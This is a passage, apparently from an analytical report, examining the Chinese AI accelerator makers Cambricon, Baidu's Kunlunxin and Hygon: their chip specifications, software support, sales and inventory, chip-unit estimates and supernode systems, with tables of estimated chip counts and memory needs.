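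Links within a server are less of a concern. Cambricon's MLU-Link gave the 290 as much bandwidth as the A100's NVLink. At 600 GB a second, the traffic for the 27,000-token prompt in the earlier example takes about 19 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes at least 200. Connecting many servers into a supernode is harder and usually requires a switch chip like T-Head's. In April 2025, Cambricon proposed a share sale of up to 4.98 billion yuan, partly to develop such a chip. The plan also included separate chips for training, language-model inference, and models that handle images and video.

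Claims about the next flagship, the Siyuan 690, conflict. First Shanghai expects it to double the 590's performance, but in the same report repeats a rumour that the next chip will match the H100. The H100's peak performance is about 3.2 times the A100's, so if the 590 is roughly equal to an A100, doubling its performance would give about 60% of an H100. Matching the H100 would be hard on the same 7-nanometre process unless each package contained much more silicon.

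The 690 is also late. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that it was still in testing and that large-scale production might slip to the second half of 2026. Almost a year later, Peddie (2026) wrote in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* that analysts expected testing of a new chip to support fourth-quarter sales. If that chip is the 690, as seems likely, Cambricon's customers were still running most of their work on the 590 in the autumn of 2026.

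### Software, and what "supported" means

The PyTorch framework passes each of a model's operations to a library written by the chip's maker. Cambricon's library is CNNL, and a second one, CNCL, moves data between chips. If CNNL lacks an operation, an engineer has to write it in BANG, Cambricon's own programming language. A tool called MagicMind turns a finished model into a program for serving. Cambricon sells all of this software as NeuWare, which First Shanghai calls the company's CUDA.

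The comparison with CUDA fairly describes what NeuWare contains, though CUDA is much older and has many more users. A model that uses only standard PyTorch operations needs little change to run on a Siyuan chip, but any custom CUDA code has to be rewritten. Cambricon has considerably reduced the work of adapting standard PyTorch models. Its 2024 annual report, as summarised by First Shanghai, lists support for PyTorch versions up to 2.5 and for three widely used open libraries, Transformers, Accelerate and DeepSpeed. Cambricon also planned to spend 1.6 billion yuan from its share sale on software for large models.

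Cambricon says it continued to adapt its software to DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan models in the first half of 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *季度营收远低于预期* (2026) adds Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. The online catalogue EvoKernel lists more models for the 590. It marks Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus as measured on the chip, and support for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 as unverified vendor claims. The catalogue is unsigned, so even its "measured" entries are weak evidence.

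It is easy to read too much into such lists. When a chip company announces support for a model on the day of its release, its engineers have presumably got the model to run and give sensible answers, but they may have used any number of chips, at any speed, for a single user. EvoKernel also records a claim that the old MLU370-X8 card supports DeepSeek V4 Pro. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights alone would need 34 of these cards, and Cambricon's bridge for the card connects four. Someone may well have made this work, but few operators would use such a setup to serve paying customers.

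Sales are better evidence that Siyuan chips serve real users. Cambricon reported large-scale deployment at internet and financial companies in the first half of 2026, when it sold 6 billion yuan's worth of chips. A buyer might take a few hundred chips to please the government, but the expense makes it unlikely that one would buy tens of thousands for that reason. No public account of a frontier-scale model on Siyuan chips is yet as specific as Alibaba's statement that Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max run on the M890 for outside customers.

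Many of the Chinese technology executives whom Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed in June were still evaluating chips from Cambricon and Hygon, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026). Their companies expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on Chinese chips over the following year, up from 30%. Morgan Stanley analysts found that buyers increasingly compare the cost of running a service and care less about peak performance, which should help a chip of the A100's class if it is cheap enough.

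### From losses to profit

In 2024 Cambricon lost 452 million yuan on revenue of 1.2 billion. In 2025 it made its first annual profit, 2.1 billion yuan on revenue of 6.5 billion. The Business Times' *Cambricon rides China AI boom to post its first annual profit* (2026) credits Beijing, which encouraged China's AI developers to adopt local chips while restrictions limited what Nvidia could sell them. The timing of the 590 also helped, since SMIC had begun making it in volume only months before 2025.

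Cambricon's revenue kept growing in 2026, but more slowly. First-half revenue was 6.0 billion yuan, 108% more than a year earlier, but year-on-year growth fell from about 160% in the first quarter to 76% in the second. *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing the business magazine Caixin, attributes the slowdown to supply constraints and stronger domestic competition. The business remained very profitable. *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026) gives a gross margin near 55%, which means that each 100 yuan of sales cost Cambricon about 45 yuan in chips, memory and other direct costs.

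Third-quarter revenue was a record 3.53 billion yuan, 104% more than a year earlier, but analysts had expected about 6.26 billion. Lianhe Zaobao, citing Bloomberg, attributes the shortfall to limited manufacturing capacity and a shortage of memory chips. Cambricon kept its target of at least 13.5 billion yuan for the year, so it needs about 4.0 billion in the fourth quarter. It is also targeting at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028 combined, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). If 2026 ends at 13.5 billion, the next two years will have to average more than 43 billion each.

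Much of this depends on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In the first half of 2025, one customer provided about 80% of Cambricon's revenue and the five largest provided 94%. Chinese media identify the largest customer as ByteDance, and Caixin reported that it had pre-ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s. In late 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* put ByteDance's share of orders at more than half. Peddie notes that Cambricon has not disclosed whether its revenue has since become less concentrated.

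Cambricon's chances of finding other buyers look mixed. It and Huawei were the only two companies on the government's approved list for buying AI hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon's Q1 revenue hits $423 million* (2026). Alibaba may become a large customer, but it and Baidu also compete with Cambricon, and four more Chinese GPU companies have gone public since December 2025. According to UDN, an employee of one Chinese GPU company told Caixin that the companies would next compete to expand domestic production fastest and win orders from the internet companies.

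### Seven quarters of inventory

Cambricon's inventory has grown faster than its sales. It rose from 1.77 billion yuan at the start of 2025 to 3.73 billion at the end of September, according to UDN's *陸AI晶片龍頭寒武紀Q3賺進5.6億人民幣 營收飆13倍、連三季賺錢*. By the end of September 2026 it was 11.66 billion. At a gross margin of 55%, the goods Cambricon sold in the third quarter of 2026 cost it about 1.6 billion yuan, so its inventory equaled more than seven quarters of sales at that pace.

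A fast-growing chip company has good reason to buy early, because SMIC's capacity and HBM are both scarce. Peddie notes that inventory can rise ahead of revenue when a company stores wafers and memory for a coming launch. In 2024, most of Cambricon's inventory was either finished goods or materials, such as wafers, that it had sent to other companies for processing.

Cambricon's finances also give reasons for concern. Dobler (2026), in *Cambricon verdient 148 Prozent mehr*, reports that the company has written down some of its inventory, which means it expects to recover less than it paid for those items. Its operations used 84 million yuan more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, and its liabilities rose 56% in three months to 7.24 billion yuan. Inventory has been an unreliable guide to sales before. First Shanghai took the increase in inventory in early 2025 as a sign of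 strong demand and secure supply, and forecast revenue of 8.4 billion yuan for that year, 1.9 billion more than Cambricon achieved.

### Did Cambricon sell half a million chips?

Late in 2025, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Cambricon was preparing to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Up to 300,000 would be Siyuan 590s and 690s, and the rest would presumably be smaller or older products. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* (2025) notes that Cambricon itself had not announced the plan.

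Even the 2025 baseline is uncertain. IDC estimates that Cambricon delivered about 116,000 chips that year, while Goldman Sachs had forecast that it would make 142,000. Chips made but not yet delivered could account for some of the difference, and the two firms may also count different products. Epoch AI bases its own estimate on Cambricon's annual report, which gives units produced and sold across all product lines, including those not meant for data centres.

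IDC reportedly put Cambricon's share of the Chinese market at about 5% in the first half of 2026. Peddie cites IDC figures showing that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million accelerators in 2025 and had 41% of the market, which implies a total of about 4 million, or 2 million per half-year. If the market stayed that size, Cambricon would have delivered about 100,000 chips in the first half of 2026, a fifth of its planned total for the year.

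Revenue provides another test. Nearly all of Cambricon's income comes from data-centre products, so dividing revenue by chips sold gives a rough average price. The 6.0 billion yuan of the first half, divided by 100,000 chips, comes to 60,000 yuan each. The 2025 figures give 56,000 yuan with IDC's count and 46,000 with Goldman's. Each price can then be turned back into a number of chips for 2026:

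| Basis for the price | Revenue per chip | Chips in first nine months of 2026 (9.53 billion yuan) | Chips in full year (13.5 billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, about 100,000 chips | 60,000 yuan | 159,000 | 225,000 |
| 2025, IDC's 116,000 chips | 56,000 yuan | 170,000 | 241,000 |
| 2025, Goldman Sachs's 142,000 chips | 46,000 yuan | 208,000 | 295,000 |

All of these estimates put Cambricon's sales far below 500,000 chips. It had sold 160,000 by the end of September, so to reach 500,000 it would have to sell 340,000 in the last three months, almost six times as many as in the third quarter. At 60,000 yuan per chip, ByteDance's reported order alone would be worth 12 billion yuan, more than Cambricon's total revenue for the nine months. The estimate is not fully independent of IDC, because two of the three prices rely on IDC's counts, but no plausible correction to those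 counts would account for a difference this large.

Analysts were more hopeful before the third-quarter results. The average forecast from twelve of them was 17.17 billion yuan of revenue for 2026, according to the investor site finanzen.net's *Erste Schätzungen* (2026). Even that would equal sales of only 286,000 chips at 60,000 yuan each.

Estimates of supply are higher than these estimates of sales. JP Morgan has reportedly estimated that Cambricon will have enough wafers for 300,000 to 350,000 chips in 2026. TrendForce warned before the year began that competition for SMIC's N+2 capacity could sharply limit the expansion. Low yield makes the competition worse, because at the 20% Bloomberg reported for Cambricon's largest chips, SMIC has to make 1.5 million to get 300,000 that work.

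### Why supply and sales differ

A lower price cannot explain the gap between Cambricon's plan and its accounts. To sell 500,000 chips for 13.5 billion yuan, the company would have to charge an average of 27,000 yuan each. That is about what a chip now costs to make, if the average price is 60,000 yuan and the gross margin is 55%. Cambricon would therefore earn almost no gross profit, but it says its margins remain high and stable.

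The product mix explains a little more. The plan included at least 200,000 lesser chips, which would lower the average price, and the late arrival of the 690 would mean fewer expensive ones. But at 60,000 yuan each, 300,000 flagship chips alone would bring in 18 billion yuan, well above the target for the whole year. Cambricon must therefore be selling far fewer than 300,000 flagships, unless it sells them for much less than its average price.

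The remaining explanation is production, and a shortage of memory fits the evidence best. Cambricon cannot sell processors that lack HBM, so they stay in inventory. Its inventory of 11.66 billion yuan equals the full cost of about 430,000 chips like those it has been selling. Much of that inventory may be something else, such as expensive memory bought in advance or parts for the 690, and the write-downs suggest that some of it will never sell at a normal price. Still, it is large enough to include the gap of 75,000 to 125,000 chips between JP Morgan's estimate and sales of 225,000.

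If many of those processors lack only memory, Cambricon could deliver them quickly once it gets some, and its sales in 2027 could rise well before SMIC's output does. If yield is the main problem, fewer of the processors in inventory are usable, and more memory would help much less.

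## Baidu's Kunlunxin: the P800 and its successors

Kunlunxin shipped about as many accelerators as Cambricon in 2025, but unlike Cambricon it had a parent company to take many of them. Its parent, Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, set up Kunlunxin in 2012 as an internal unit to design chips for its own services. Kunlunxin now operates independently, though Baidu owned 57.67% of it in May 2026, according to the technology news site DoNews. It also sells to Tencent, one of Baidu's main competitors.

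### Inside the P800

The P800 is the third generation of a design that Baidu calls XPU. In the second generation, according to an article on the developer site besthub.dev, six engines do the matrix arithmetic and eight clusters of general-purpose cores handle other calculations. The P800 probably keeps this division. The division makes the chip less flexible than a GPU, but engineers can still program the clusters to do calculations that the matrix engines can't.

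*Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026), by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, lists the P800 at 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second, up from 128 trillion for its predecessor. TechInsights considers it comparable to Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. If the P800 runs twice as fast at 8 bits, its 8-bit peak is about 35% of the H100's. Sixteen P800s would then need at least 0.16 seconds to process the 27,000-token prompt in the earlier example, or 0.31 seconds if the chip is no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

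The P800's memory capacity has to be inferred. According to aifun.cc, a product directory that mostly repeats company claims, it was the first Chinese chip on which a single machine could run the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, each chip in an eight-chip machine would need at least 84 GB, so 96 GB is a reasonable guess. But Kunlunxin also offers sixteen-chip machines, where 42 GB per chip would be enough. There is no similar evidence for the memory bandwidth, so the P800's decode speed is as uncertain as that of T-Head's and Cambricon's chips.

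Kunlunxin has a plugin for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. In a developer's test of the plugin published on besthub.dev, one P800 running Qwen3-8B, a small model, produced 1,667 tokens a second, and eight running Qwen3-32B produced 1,184. The larger model has four times as many parameters, so eight chips should ideally have produced about twice the single chip's output, or 3,300 tokens a second. They produced about a third of that. The two runs may have handled different numbers of requests, but some of the loss is probably time the chips spent exchanging partial results.

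### Faster than an H20?

The best-known comparison between the P800 and an Nvidia chip comes from the Chinese business magazine Caijing. According to a 2026 World Journal report on the Caijing article, an engineer at a local state-owned computing firm tested inference on the P800, Alibaba's PPU (presumably the Zhenwu 810E) and Huawei's Ascend 910B. The P800 and the PPU both had higher token throughput than Nvidia's H20 when they ran versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen that engineers had adapted to them.

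Throughput is the total number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users. In World Journal's account, the engineer gave no throughput figures and did not specify the number of chips, prompt length, number of simultaneous requests or number format. It is also unclear how fast each user got an answer, or whether anyone had tuned the H20's software as carefully.

The result is still plausible because of how Nvidia weakened the H20. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, less than half of the P800's, but left it with 4 TB a second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. At 8 bits, the H20 can do 296 trillion operations a second, or 74 for every byte it reads. Each token in a batch needs two operations per byte of weights, so with more than about 37 users, the H20 is limited by arithmetic rather than bandwidth. A chip with a higher peak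 arithmetic speed can then outperform it, even with slower memory.

This threshold applies to a model that uses all its parameters for every token, as some Qwen models do. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so each expert gets about one token in 32, and the threshold rises to about 1,200 users. The P800 also has an advantage on long prompts, because processing the prompt (prefill) is mostly arithmetic. A busy server could therefore generate more tokens with P800s, while a single user waiting for a long answer would probably get it faster from an H20.

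Tuning could easily decide such a comparison. According to Baidu's figures in a sponsored article on Caixin's website, an automated research system called ERNIE Evolve produced a version of Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash model setup that generated text on the P800 about 6.2 times as fast as the starting version in a test of low-delay serving. Engineers set the goal and marked the code the system could change, and it then proposed, wrote and tested changes. The best version passed every check for correct output. One failed attempt replaced a specialised method of moving data between chips with a general one, and speed fell by 14%.

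A sixfold gain suggests that the starting version used the chip badly, so other models may gain less. Still, if an untuned model can run at a sixth of the speed of a tuned one, whether the P800 beats the H20 or falls far behind it could depend on who prepared the software. An operator who obtains an unfamiliar model will start closer to the untuned speed. Systems like ERNIE Evolve could make tuning much faster, because they do work that specialists used to do.

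Baidu also adapts its models to the chip. It built ERNIE Lightning, a search model, to run on a single machine with eight Kunlun chips. The model reads only part of the stored conversation for each new token. Baidu says tuning the model and chip together cut the cost of a call by more than 30% and raised the return on investment by 50% over similar chips. Eastmoney's *百度加快布局推理芯片 昆仑芯M300与天池1024卡超节点计划明年上市* (2026) points out that Baidu has not explained how it calculated that return, which chips it compared or how it ran the tests.

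### Tianchi and the 30,000-chip cluster

Baidu launched supernodes of 32 and 64 P800s in April 2025, according to TMTPost's *Baidu Pushes Into AI Chip Development as Large Models Drive Demand*. A later version, Tianchi 256, links 256 of them and has four times the interconnect bandwidth. If each P800 has 96 GB, all three could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest model in the earlier examples, at one byte per parameter:

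| P800s in the supernode | Total memory | Left after 2,800 GB of weights | Conversations of 5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 GB | 272 GB | 54 |
| 64 | 6,144 GB | 3,344 GB | 668 |
| 256 | 24,576 GB | 21,776 GB | 4,355 |

In September 2026 Baidu said data centres around China had installed on the order of a thousand cabinets of Tianchi supernodes, Securities Times reported. If each cabinet held 32 or 64 chips, that would be 32,000 or 64,000 accelerators, a plausible share of Kunlunxin's shipments. Baidu also described Tianchi as fully domestic but did not say whether that includes the memory.

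The largest single installation Baidu has announced is a cluster of about 30,000 P800s. When Robin Li, Baidu's founder, presented it in April 2025, Baidu claimed that it could simultaneously train several models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Baidu now says that Tianchi supports training models with a trillion parameters. In neither case did Baidu name a model it had trained this way.

If used for serving, the same 30,000 chips could hold 1,875 copies of a trillion-parameter model and about 200,000 conversations at once. This assumes sixteen chips per copy, each with 96 GB of memory, as in the earlier example.

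Baidu announced a much larger supernode on 12 November 2026 and plans to sell it in 2027, a year earlier than its previous roadmap had scheduled a system of this size. Eastmoney's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026), a report originally from Southern Metropolis Daily, describes a system of eight cabinets with 128 chips each. The 1,024 chips exchange data over optical fibre, which is faster than copper cable and uses less power. Baidu claims three times the inference performance of the previous generation and says the system can train a model with 5 trillion parameters.

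Such a system is far bigger than one copy of any current Chinese model needs, so the extra size is more useful for training than for serving. It could help serving somewhat, since an operator can spread a model's experts over more chips, as DeepSeek did on Huawei's cards. Baidu is also adding a cabinet that stores KV caches between the steps of a long conversation. The cabinet would not help with a new conversation, but when the cache for the earlier text is already stored, Baidu says users wait 90% less time for the first word and total output rises sevenfold.

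### The M100 for inference, the M300 for both

Kunlunxin's next two chips are the M100, a cheaper chip for inference, and the M300, a flagship for both training and inference. Sources told Southern Metropolis Daily that the 1,024-chip supernode will use the M300, so the supernode cannot go on sale before that chip is ready.

In November 2025, Baidu announced plans to launch the M100 in early 2026 and the M300 in 2027. Kunlunxin first showed the M100 publicly in July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai. In September, the chip entered a government catalogue of AI chips certified as secure and reliable, which helps it compete for orders from public bodies that are replacing foreign technology.

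It is less clear whether customers can get an M100. Kunlunxin said on 12 November that the chip was on the market, according to EconoTimes' *Baidu Plans Kunlunxin M300 for 2027, N-Architecture Chips by 2028* (2026) and several Chinese outlets, some of which added that it had arrived on schedule. Four days later, Baidu (2026) said in its third-quarter results that it expected the M100 to be ready for volume production by the end of the year. The two statements are compatible if Kunlunxin has been taking orders or delivering small batches. But volume production at the end of 2026 is most of a year later than the original plan implied, and it means nearly all the recent Kunlun chips in service are still P800s.

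The M300 is still due in 2027. Baidu promises improvements in the chip's computing power, memory and links but has published no specifications. Several chips with a new design, the N architecture, are to follow by 2028.

### From Samsung to TSMC, and then?

Kunlunxin has changed manufacturers at least once, and the export rules have probably forced another change since:

| Chip | Production | Peak at 16 bits, per second | Memory | Maker of the processor |
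|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun 1 | 2020 | 64 trillion | 16 GB HBM | Samsung |
| Kunlun 2 | 2021 | 128 trillion | GDDR6 | TSMC |
| P800 | In large clusters by early 2025 | 345 trillion | Not published | Not published |
| M100 | Expected by end of 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| M300 | Planned for 2027 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Samsung (2019) announced with Baidu that it would make the first Kunlun chip on its 14-nanometre process. Samsung also packaged the chip, mounting the processor and two stacks of HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun I SoC Digital Floorplan Analysis*. Baidu moved to TSMC for the second generation and dropped HBM, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis*. The second chip instead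 used GDDR6, the memory found on graphics cards. Both generations had a memory bandwidth of 512 GB a second, less than a sixth of the H100's.

TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) compares two versions of the P800, one in a Samsung package and one with an interposer made in China. Both fit the same socket on the board. Samsung may also have made the processor inside, as it did for Kunlun 1, but the package alone does not prove this.

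Since January 2025, American rules have required foundries to treat most advanced chips for Chinese designers as restricted unless an approved company certifies otherwise. This largely prevents Samsung and TSMC from making a chip like the P800. Chinese packaging lets Kunlunxin keep selling the same card without Samsung's packaging lines, provided it has processors to package. These could come from stock built up before the rules changed, which would eventually run out, or from a Chinese foundry, most likely SMIC, where Kunlunxin would have to compete with Cambricon for capacity. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes Chinese companies' access to advanced processors, HBM and packaging as severely constrained. That could explain why the M100 is late, though Baidu has given no reason.

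### Selling to companies other than Baidu

Reports from June 2026 disagree about whether Baidu is still Kunlunxin's main customer. Reuters wrote in *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Kunlunxin mainly supplied its parent but had expanded outside sales over the previous two years. Someone at Kunlunxin told Southern Metropolis Daily that outside business had overtaken supplies to Baidu. Kunlunxin has an interest in making that claim because it is preparing to list, but the Reuters sentence is general background and may have been out of date.

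Kunlunxin has considerable sales outside Baidu. TMTPost lists customers including China Merchants Bank, China Southern Power Grid and the carmaker Geely, with installations ranging from dozens of chips to tens of thousands. DoNews reports orders worth a billion yuan from the telecoms operator China Mobile. Baidu said in November that it had sold more than 30 Kunlun clusters, but did not give their sizes. In May it said that several clusters of 10,000 P800s had gone to customers since the start of 2025.

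One of Reuters' sources named Tencent as a customer, and other sources said ByteDance was considering the chips. ByteDance has denied buying from Kunlunxin, but that does not rule out that it considered doing so. An order from ByteDance could quickly change Kunlunxin's position, as ByteDance's orders did for Cambricon.

Other companies can also rent the chips. Baidu's revenue from rented accelerators rose 191% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. More customers paid in advance, and the three largest renewed their contracts for several years. Baidu does not report how much of this computing runs on Kunlun chips and how much on Nvidia's, so the growth is only indirect evidence of demand for the P800. Baidu said on its August results call that it expected good business for Kunlunxin because Chinese buyers would have no alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство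 ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026). These buyers might leave if Nvidia's chips became freely available again.

### Second place, with 116,000 chips

IDC ranked Huawei first, Kunlunxin second and Cambricon third among Chinese suppliers in the second half of 2025, according to World Journal. But in IDC's shipment figures for the whole year, T-Head is second with 265,000 chips, more than twice Kunlunxin's 116,000. If both rankings use the same measure, they can both be right only if T-Head shipped at least 149,000 chips in the first half and then fell behind Kunlunxin in the second.

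More likely, the ranking leaves T-Head out. According to the Caijing article, at least nine Chinese companies have shipments or orders above 10,000 chips, and the nine that World Journal names do not include T-Head, although the engineer in the same article had tested its chip. Without T-Head, Kunlunxin's second place fits the annual figures, which put it nearly level with Cambricon.

Kunlunxin's reported revenue also looks low for the 116,000 chips IDC counted. DoNews reported in December 2025 that the company's revenue for the year had passed 2 billion yuan, which works out to about 17,000 yuan per chip. Caijing puts the price of Chinese inference chips at 30,000 to 200,000 yuan, and even at 30,000 yuan each, 116,000 chips would bring in 3.5 billion yuan. Final revenue may have been well above 2 billion yuan, Baidu may pay less because it is Kunlunxin's parent, or IDC's count may include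 older, cheaper cards.

IDC put Kunlunxin's share of China's accelerator market at 4% in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin may defer HK IPO in 2027* (2026). If the market was still about 2 million accelerators per half-year, that is roughly 80,000 chips, well above Kunlunxin's average pace in 2025.

### Shares in exchange for chip orders

Kunlunxin filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026. Its last funding round had valued it at 21 billion yuan. The Information reported that by late June it was seeking a valuation of 50 billion dollars, about 16 times as much, but Reuters, which relayed the report, could not verify it. The Information also reported that Kunlunxin had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted.

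These terms are hard to reconcile with how many chips Kunlunxin can make. Bloomberg put the planned share sale at about $2 billion. If every investor accepted the terms, they would have to buy $6 billion to $14 billion worth of chips (40 to 94 billion yuan). At the 60,000 yuan that Cambricon gets per chip, that is 670,000 to 1.6 million chips, roughly 6 to 13 times Kunlunxin's 2025 shipments. Either the condition applied only to some investors or the purchases would be spread over many years.

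Such orders are weak evidence of demand for the chips themselves. Verdict notes that shares of Biren, another Chinese chip designer, rose 82% on their first day in Hong Kong that January. An investor who bought $100 million of Kunlunxin shares and saw the same rise would gain $82 million, equal to a 27% discount on $300 million of chips or a 12% discount on $700 million. A supplier that could already sell everything it made would have little reason to offer that. Kunlunxin may have wanted commitments for the M100 and M300 before paying for wafers and memory, or more outside revenue to justify its valuation. The request suggests that in June it expected to have chips to sell, or wanted investors to think so.

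Kunlunxin has not yet listed in Hong Kong. In May it also began preparing to list in Shanghai, but investors expected the Hong Kong listing to come first. Bloomberg reported on 3 November that China's securities regulator had still not approved the Hong Kong listing and that the shares might not trade until 2027. People close to the deal had expected approval in the summer. Baidu denied the report and said that it could not discuss a confidential filing. HK01's *傳百度AI晶片「崑崙芯」推遲赴港IPO上市 料延至2027年* adds that enthusiasm for AI shares has cooled since September, which makes shares less valuable as an incentive to buy chips. A 2027 listing would still match the plan first reported in December 2025, which was to file in 2026 and list the following year.

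## Hygon: accelerators from a maker of server processors

Hygon is best known for server processors, the general-purpose chips that run a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. It also sells accelerators under the name DCU, for deep-learning computing unit. Its annual report (海光信息, *2025年年度报告*, 2026) defines a DCU as a coprocessor with a general-purpose GPU architecture, so DCUs are much closer to Nvidia's chips than Cambricon's or Kunlunxin's more specialised designs are. DCUs also handle 64-bit arithmetic, which physics and weather simulations need and AI models do not, and many of Hygon's customers use them for both simulations and AI.

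### The 2016 agreement with AMD

Hygon, founded in 2014, got its processor technology from the American company AMD. Their 2016 joint-venture agreement gave Hygon access to x86, the instruction set that about 85% of the world's server processors used in 2024, according to ServerNews. Hygon's processors can therefore run most existing server software unchanged.

AMD also provided technical support until June 2019, when the US government put Hygon on the Entity List. Hygon has developed later generations itself but still uses the licensed technology. In its 2022 listing document, available through Eastmoney, Hygon warns that further American restrictions could end its right to use that technology. The agreement also allows AMD to use whatever Hygon derives from AMD's designs, though Hygon thinks this unlikely because their designs have since diverged.

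ServerNews describes the accelerators as Hygon's own development. Hygon began designing the first one, Shensuan-1, in 2018 and sold it in quantity from 2021. The listing document leaves open whether some GPU technology was licensed from AMD. It says AMD licensed "high-end processor" technology, a term Hygon uses for both its processors and its DCUs, and AMD also makes GPUs. Similar software does not show whether it was, since AMD publishes its GPU software openly and anyone can build a chip that works with it.

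### What compatibility with AMD's software provides

Like the Chinese suppliers, AMD needs a way to run programs written for CUDA. It developed HIP, a programming interface whose commands follow CUDA's so closely that a tool can translate much of the code automatically. Hygon's software package, DTK, is compatible with HIP, so an engineer moving a model to a DCU can often start from code already adapted for AMD's chips. An engineer moving a model to a Cambricon chip has to rewrite any custom CUDA code in Cambricon's own language.

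Moving large programs to Hygon's accelerators still takes work. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations on CPU/DCU Heterogeneous Clusters* (2026) describes moving a physics simulation from CUDA to Hygon's BW1000. The researchers rewrote the part of the program that controls the accelerator, then compared the new version with the original on an Nvidia V100 to check that they had not slowed it down.

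HIP also doesn't correct for assumptions that programmers have made about the hardware. The fastest CUDA code depends on details such as the size of Nvidia's on-chip memory and the way its chips run threads in groups of 32. AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. If DCUs do the same, translated code may give correct answers but leave much of the chip idle. Libraries that Nvidia distributes only in compiled form cannot be translated this way.

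Measurements on the K100AI, an older DCU, show how much speed can be lost. In *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026), an AI agent adapted DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, to this chip. The agent started from a version of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, that Hygon had adapted for the newer BW1000.

| Test on the K100AI | Time per token, first correct version | Time per token, after tuning | Tokens per second for each user, before and after |
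|---|---|---|---|
| One request, 128,000 tokens of context | 113 ms | 43 ms | 9 → 23 |
| Eight requests, 32,000 tokens of context | 196 ms | 109 ms | 5 → 9 |

The first correct version, though built on Hygon's own adapted software, ran at well under half the speed that the agent eventually reached for a single user. Batching eight users together raised total output to only about 74 tokens a second, roughly three times the single-user rate, even though their contexts were much shorter. The tuned model answered 96% of the questions correctly in a school mathematics test and 66% in a test of graduate-level science, so tuning for speed had not broken it.

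Hygon says it has adapted its chips to 365 mainstream models and that these cover 99% of all non-closed models. Like Cambricon's lists, this shows that the models run, but not how fast.

### The BW1000 and a chip comparable to the A100

By the end of 2025, Hygon was selling its third accelerator generation, Shensuan-3, and developing the fourth. Customers usually see other names, and the Z100, K100AI and BW1000 probably belong to the first, second and third generations. The newer Tianxi series is harder to match to a generation because Hygon has said little about what is in it.

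The BW1000 has 64 GB of HBM2e memory, a third less than T-Head's 810E. Nvidia's 80 GB A100 gets about 2 TB a second of memory bandwidth from five 16 GB stacks of HBM2e, so four such stacks would give the BW1000 an estimated 1.6 TB a second.

In June 2026 Hygon presented a new accelerator along with five other chips. Mujtaba reports in *Hygon Lays Out Ground-Breaking Plans For China’s Domestic Tech Market* that the accelerator has HBM and very fast links to other chips, and that Hygon considers it comparable to Nvidia's A100. That puts it in the same class as Kunlunxin's P800 and Cambricon's 590, six years after the A100's release. It is unclear whether the comparison covers memory and links as well as arithmetic.

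The accelerator's published number formats are 64-bit and two kinds of 16-bit. Hygon lists 8-bit integers for its new server processor but not for the accelerator, though it calls the accelerator "full-precision", which may mean it supports them too. If the chip lacks 8-bit arithmetic, an operator can store each parameter in one byte and convert it to 16 bits before use. Decode would slow down little, because the chip would read the same number of bytes from memory. Prefill would take about twice as long as with 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen chips with the A100's peak speeds would need at least 0.17 seconds at 8 bits, or 0.35 seconds at 16, to process the 27,000-token prompt in the earlier example.

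Fewest chips that hold the weights alone, at one byte and at half a byte per parameter:

| Model | BW1000 (64 GB) | New accelerator, if it has 80 GB like the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 16 / 8 | 13 / 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion | 25 / 13 | 20 / 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | 44 / 22 | 35 / 18 |

Sixteen BW1000s can hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, but that leaves only 24 GB, enough for four conversations of 5 GB each. A practical installation would use about 24 chips, in three eight-chip servers. Together they have 1,536 GB, the same as the sixteen 96 GB chips in the earlier example, and can hold the same 107 conversations. At 1.6 TB a second per chip, reading all of that memory would take 40 milliseconds, so each user would get at most 25 tokens a second and the servers would produce at most about 2,700 in total.

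So the chip Hygon already sells could run a trillion-parameter model if the three servers can exchange data fast enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least six eight-chip servers at one byte per parameter, and more of its traffic would have to pass between servers.

### Switches and network chips

Four of the other chips Hygon presented in June carry data. Their purpose is to let it build large systems without buying switches from Nvidia or the American company Broadcom:

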